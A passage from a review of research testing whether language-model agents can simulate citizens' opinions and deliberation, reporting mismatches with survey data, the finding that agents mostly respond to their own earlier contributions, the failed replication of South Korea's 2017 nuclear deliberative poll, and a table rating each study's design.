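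For GPT-6-sol, the main model, the share of simulated citizens choosing a given answer differed from the survey figure by an average of 29 percentage points across demographic groups. On one question about work and family, all the simulated citizens chose the same side, compared with 61% of real people. When the survey showed one group favouring a position more than another, the simulated groups differed in the same direction in 49 of 110 comparisons, in the opposite direction in 51, and not at all in ten. Simulated citizens given detailed life stories matched the survey no better than those given basic facts such as age and region.

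The researchers then put the simulated citizens into groups of six, three on each side of a question, for three rounds of debate. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides. The transcripts looked like deliberation, and the simulated citizens engaged with one another more as the debate went on.

To see whether the agents were influencing one another, the researchers ran the same rooms again but let each agent see only its own earlier contributions. For five of the six models, the average final split changed by no more than half an agent. Seeing the others' contributions did change the outcome in some rooms, mostly on the one question that had divided the simulated citizens from the start. But much of the movement, which a reader of the debate transcripts could easily have credited to persuasion, came from agents responding to their own earlier contributions.

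Groups in which nobody changed sides also scored about as well as, or better than, groups in which people did for the quality of their discussion. This supports Flechtner's view that good manners and well-argued speeches reveal little about whether a group is reasoning together.

Another finding by Jang and colleagues may help explain Flechtner's small gains. When they restated an agent's starting position in one line, far fewer agents changed sides. Flechtner's second survey listed each agent's earlier ratings and rankings before asking for new ones. His agents may have kept their first answers partly because the prompt repeated them, whereas people filling in a second questionnaire days later would have forgotten many of theirs. Rerunning some of his groups without the reminder would be enough to test this.

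The hardest test used South Korea's 2017 deliberative poll on two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. Jang and colleagues built agents from the survey records of 498 respondents, so the models no longer had to predict people's opinions from their age and region. The agents still failed to reproduce the panel's initial opinions or how those opinions later changed.

The researchers had switched off the models' extended reasoning, and several of the six models were small, so a stronger system might do better. But the failure with GPT-6-sol suggests that the age of Flechtner's models doesn't explain everything. For now, a simulated panel cannot replace a human one. Jang and colleagues think simulated debates are better used to find arguments. On the island, the organisers could run one after the vote to look for considerations that the 24 citizens had missed. Running it earlier would risk exposing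 the panel to AI-written arguments.

### Which requirements each study meets

These experiments mostly concern public policy. Other studies put moral cases to groups of AIs but do not convene a human panel. *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash jointly assign blame in 1,000 everyday conflicts from Reddit, either answering at the same time or taking turns. Keshmirian and colleagues set up discussions between copies of a model, also without a human panel. Both designs can show how discussion changes an AI's verdict, but not whether careful people would agree with it.

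Three earlier studies each included another part of the test. Kilov and colleagues used unpublished stories, Mugu and colleagues kept physicians and models from seeing one another's answers, and the head and neck cancer study consulted models before a real panel met.

In the table, "partly" under sealed verdicts means the AI answered before the panel or separately from it, but apparently with no public record to rule out later changes. "Probably" under unaided panels means the assemblies were ordinary human ones, but nobody seems to have checked for AI use.

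| Study | Sealed verdict | New cases | Unaided panel | Parallel panels | Moral question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hewitt and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | A few |
| Kreia Umbelino and Veri | No | No | Probably | Perhaps on a few topics | Some |
| Flechtner | No | No | Probably | AI groups only | Some |
| Jang and colleagues | No | No | Yes, in 2017 | No | No |
| *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates* | No | No | No human panel | No | Yes |
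| Keshmirian and colleagues | No | No | No human panel | AI groups only | Yes |
| Kilov and colleagues (2025) | No | Partly | People answered alone | No | Yes |
| Mugu and colleagues | Partly | Partly | Physicians answered alone | No | Yes |
| Head and neck cancer study | Partly | Yes | Probably | No | No |
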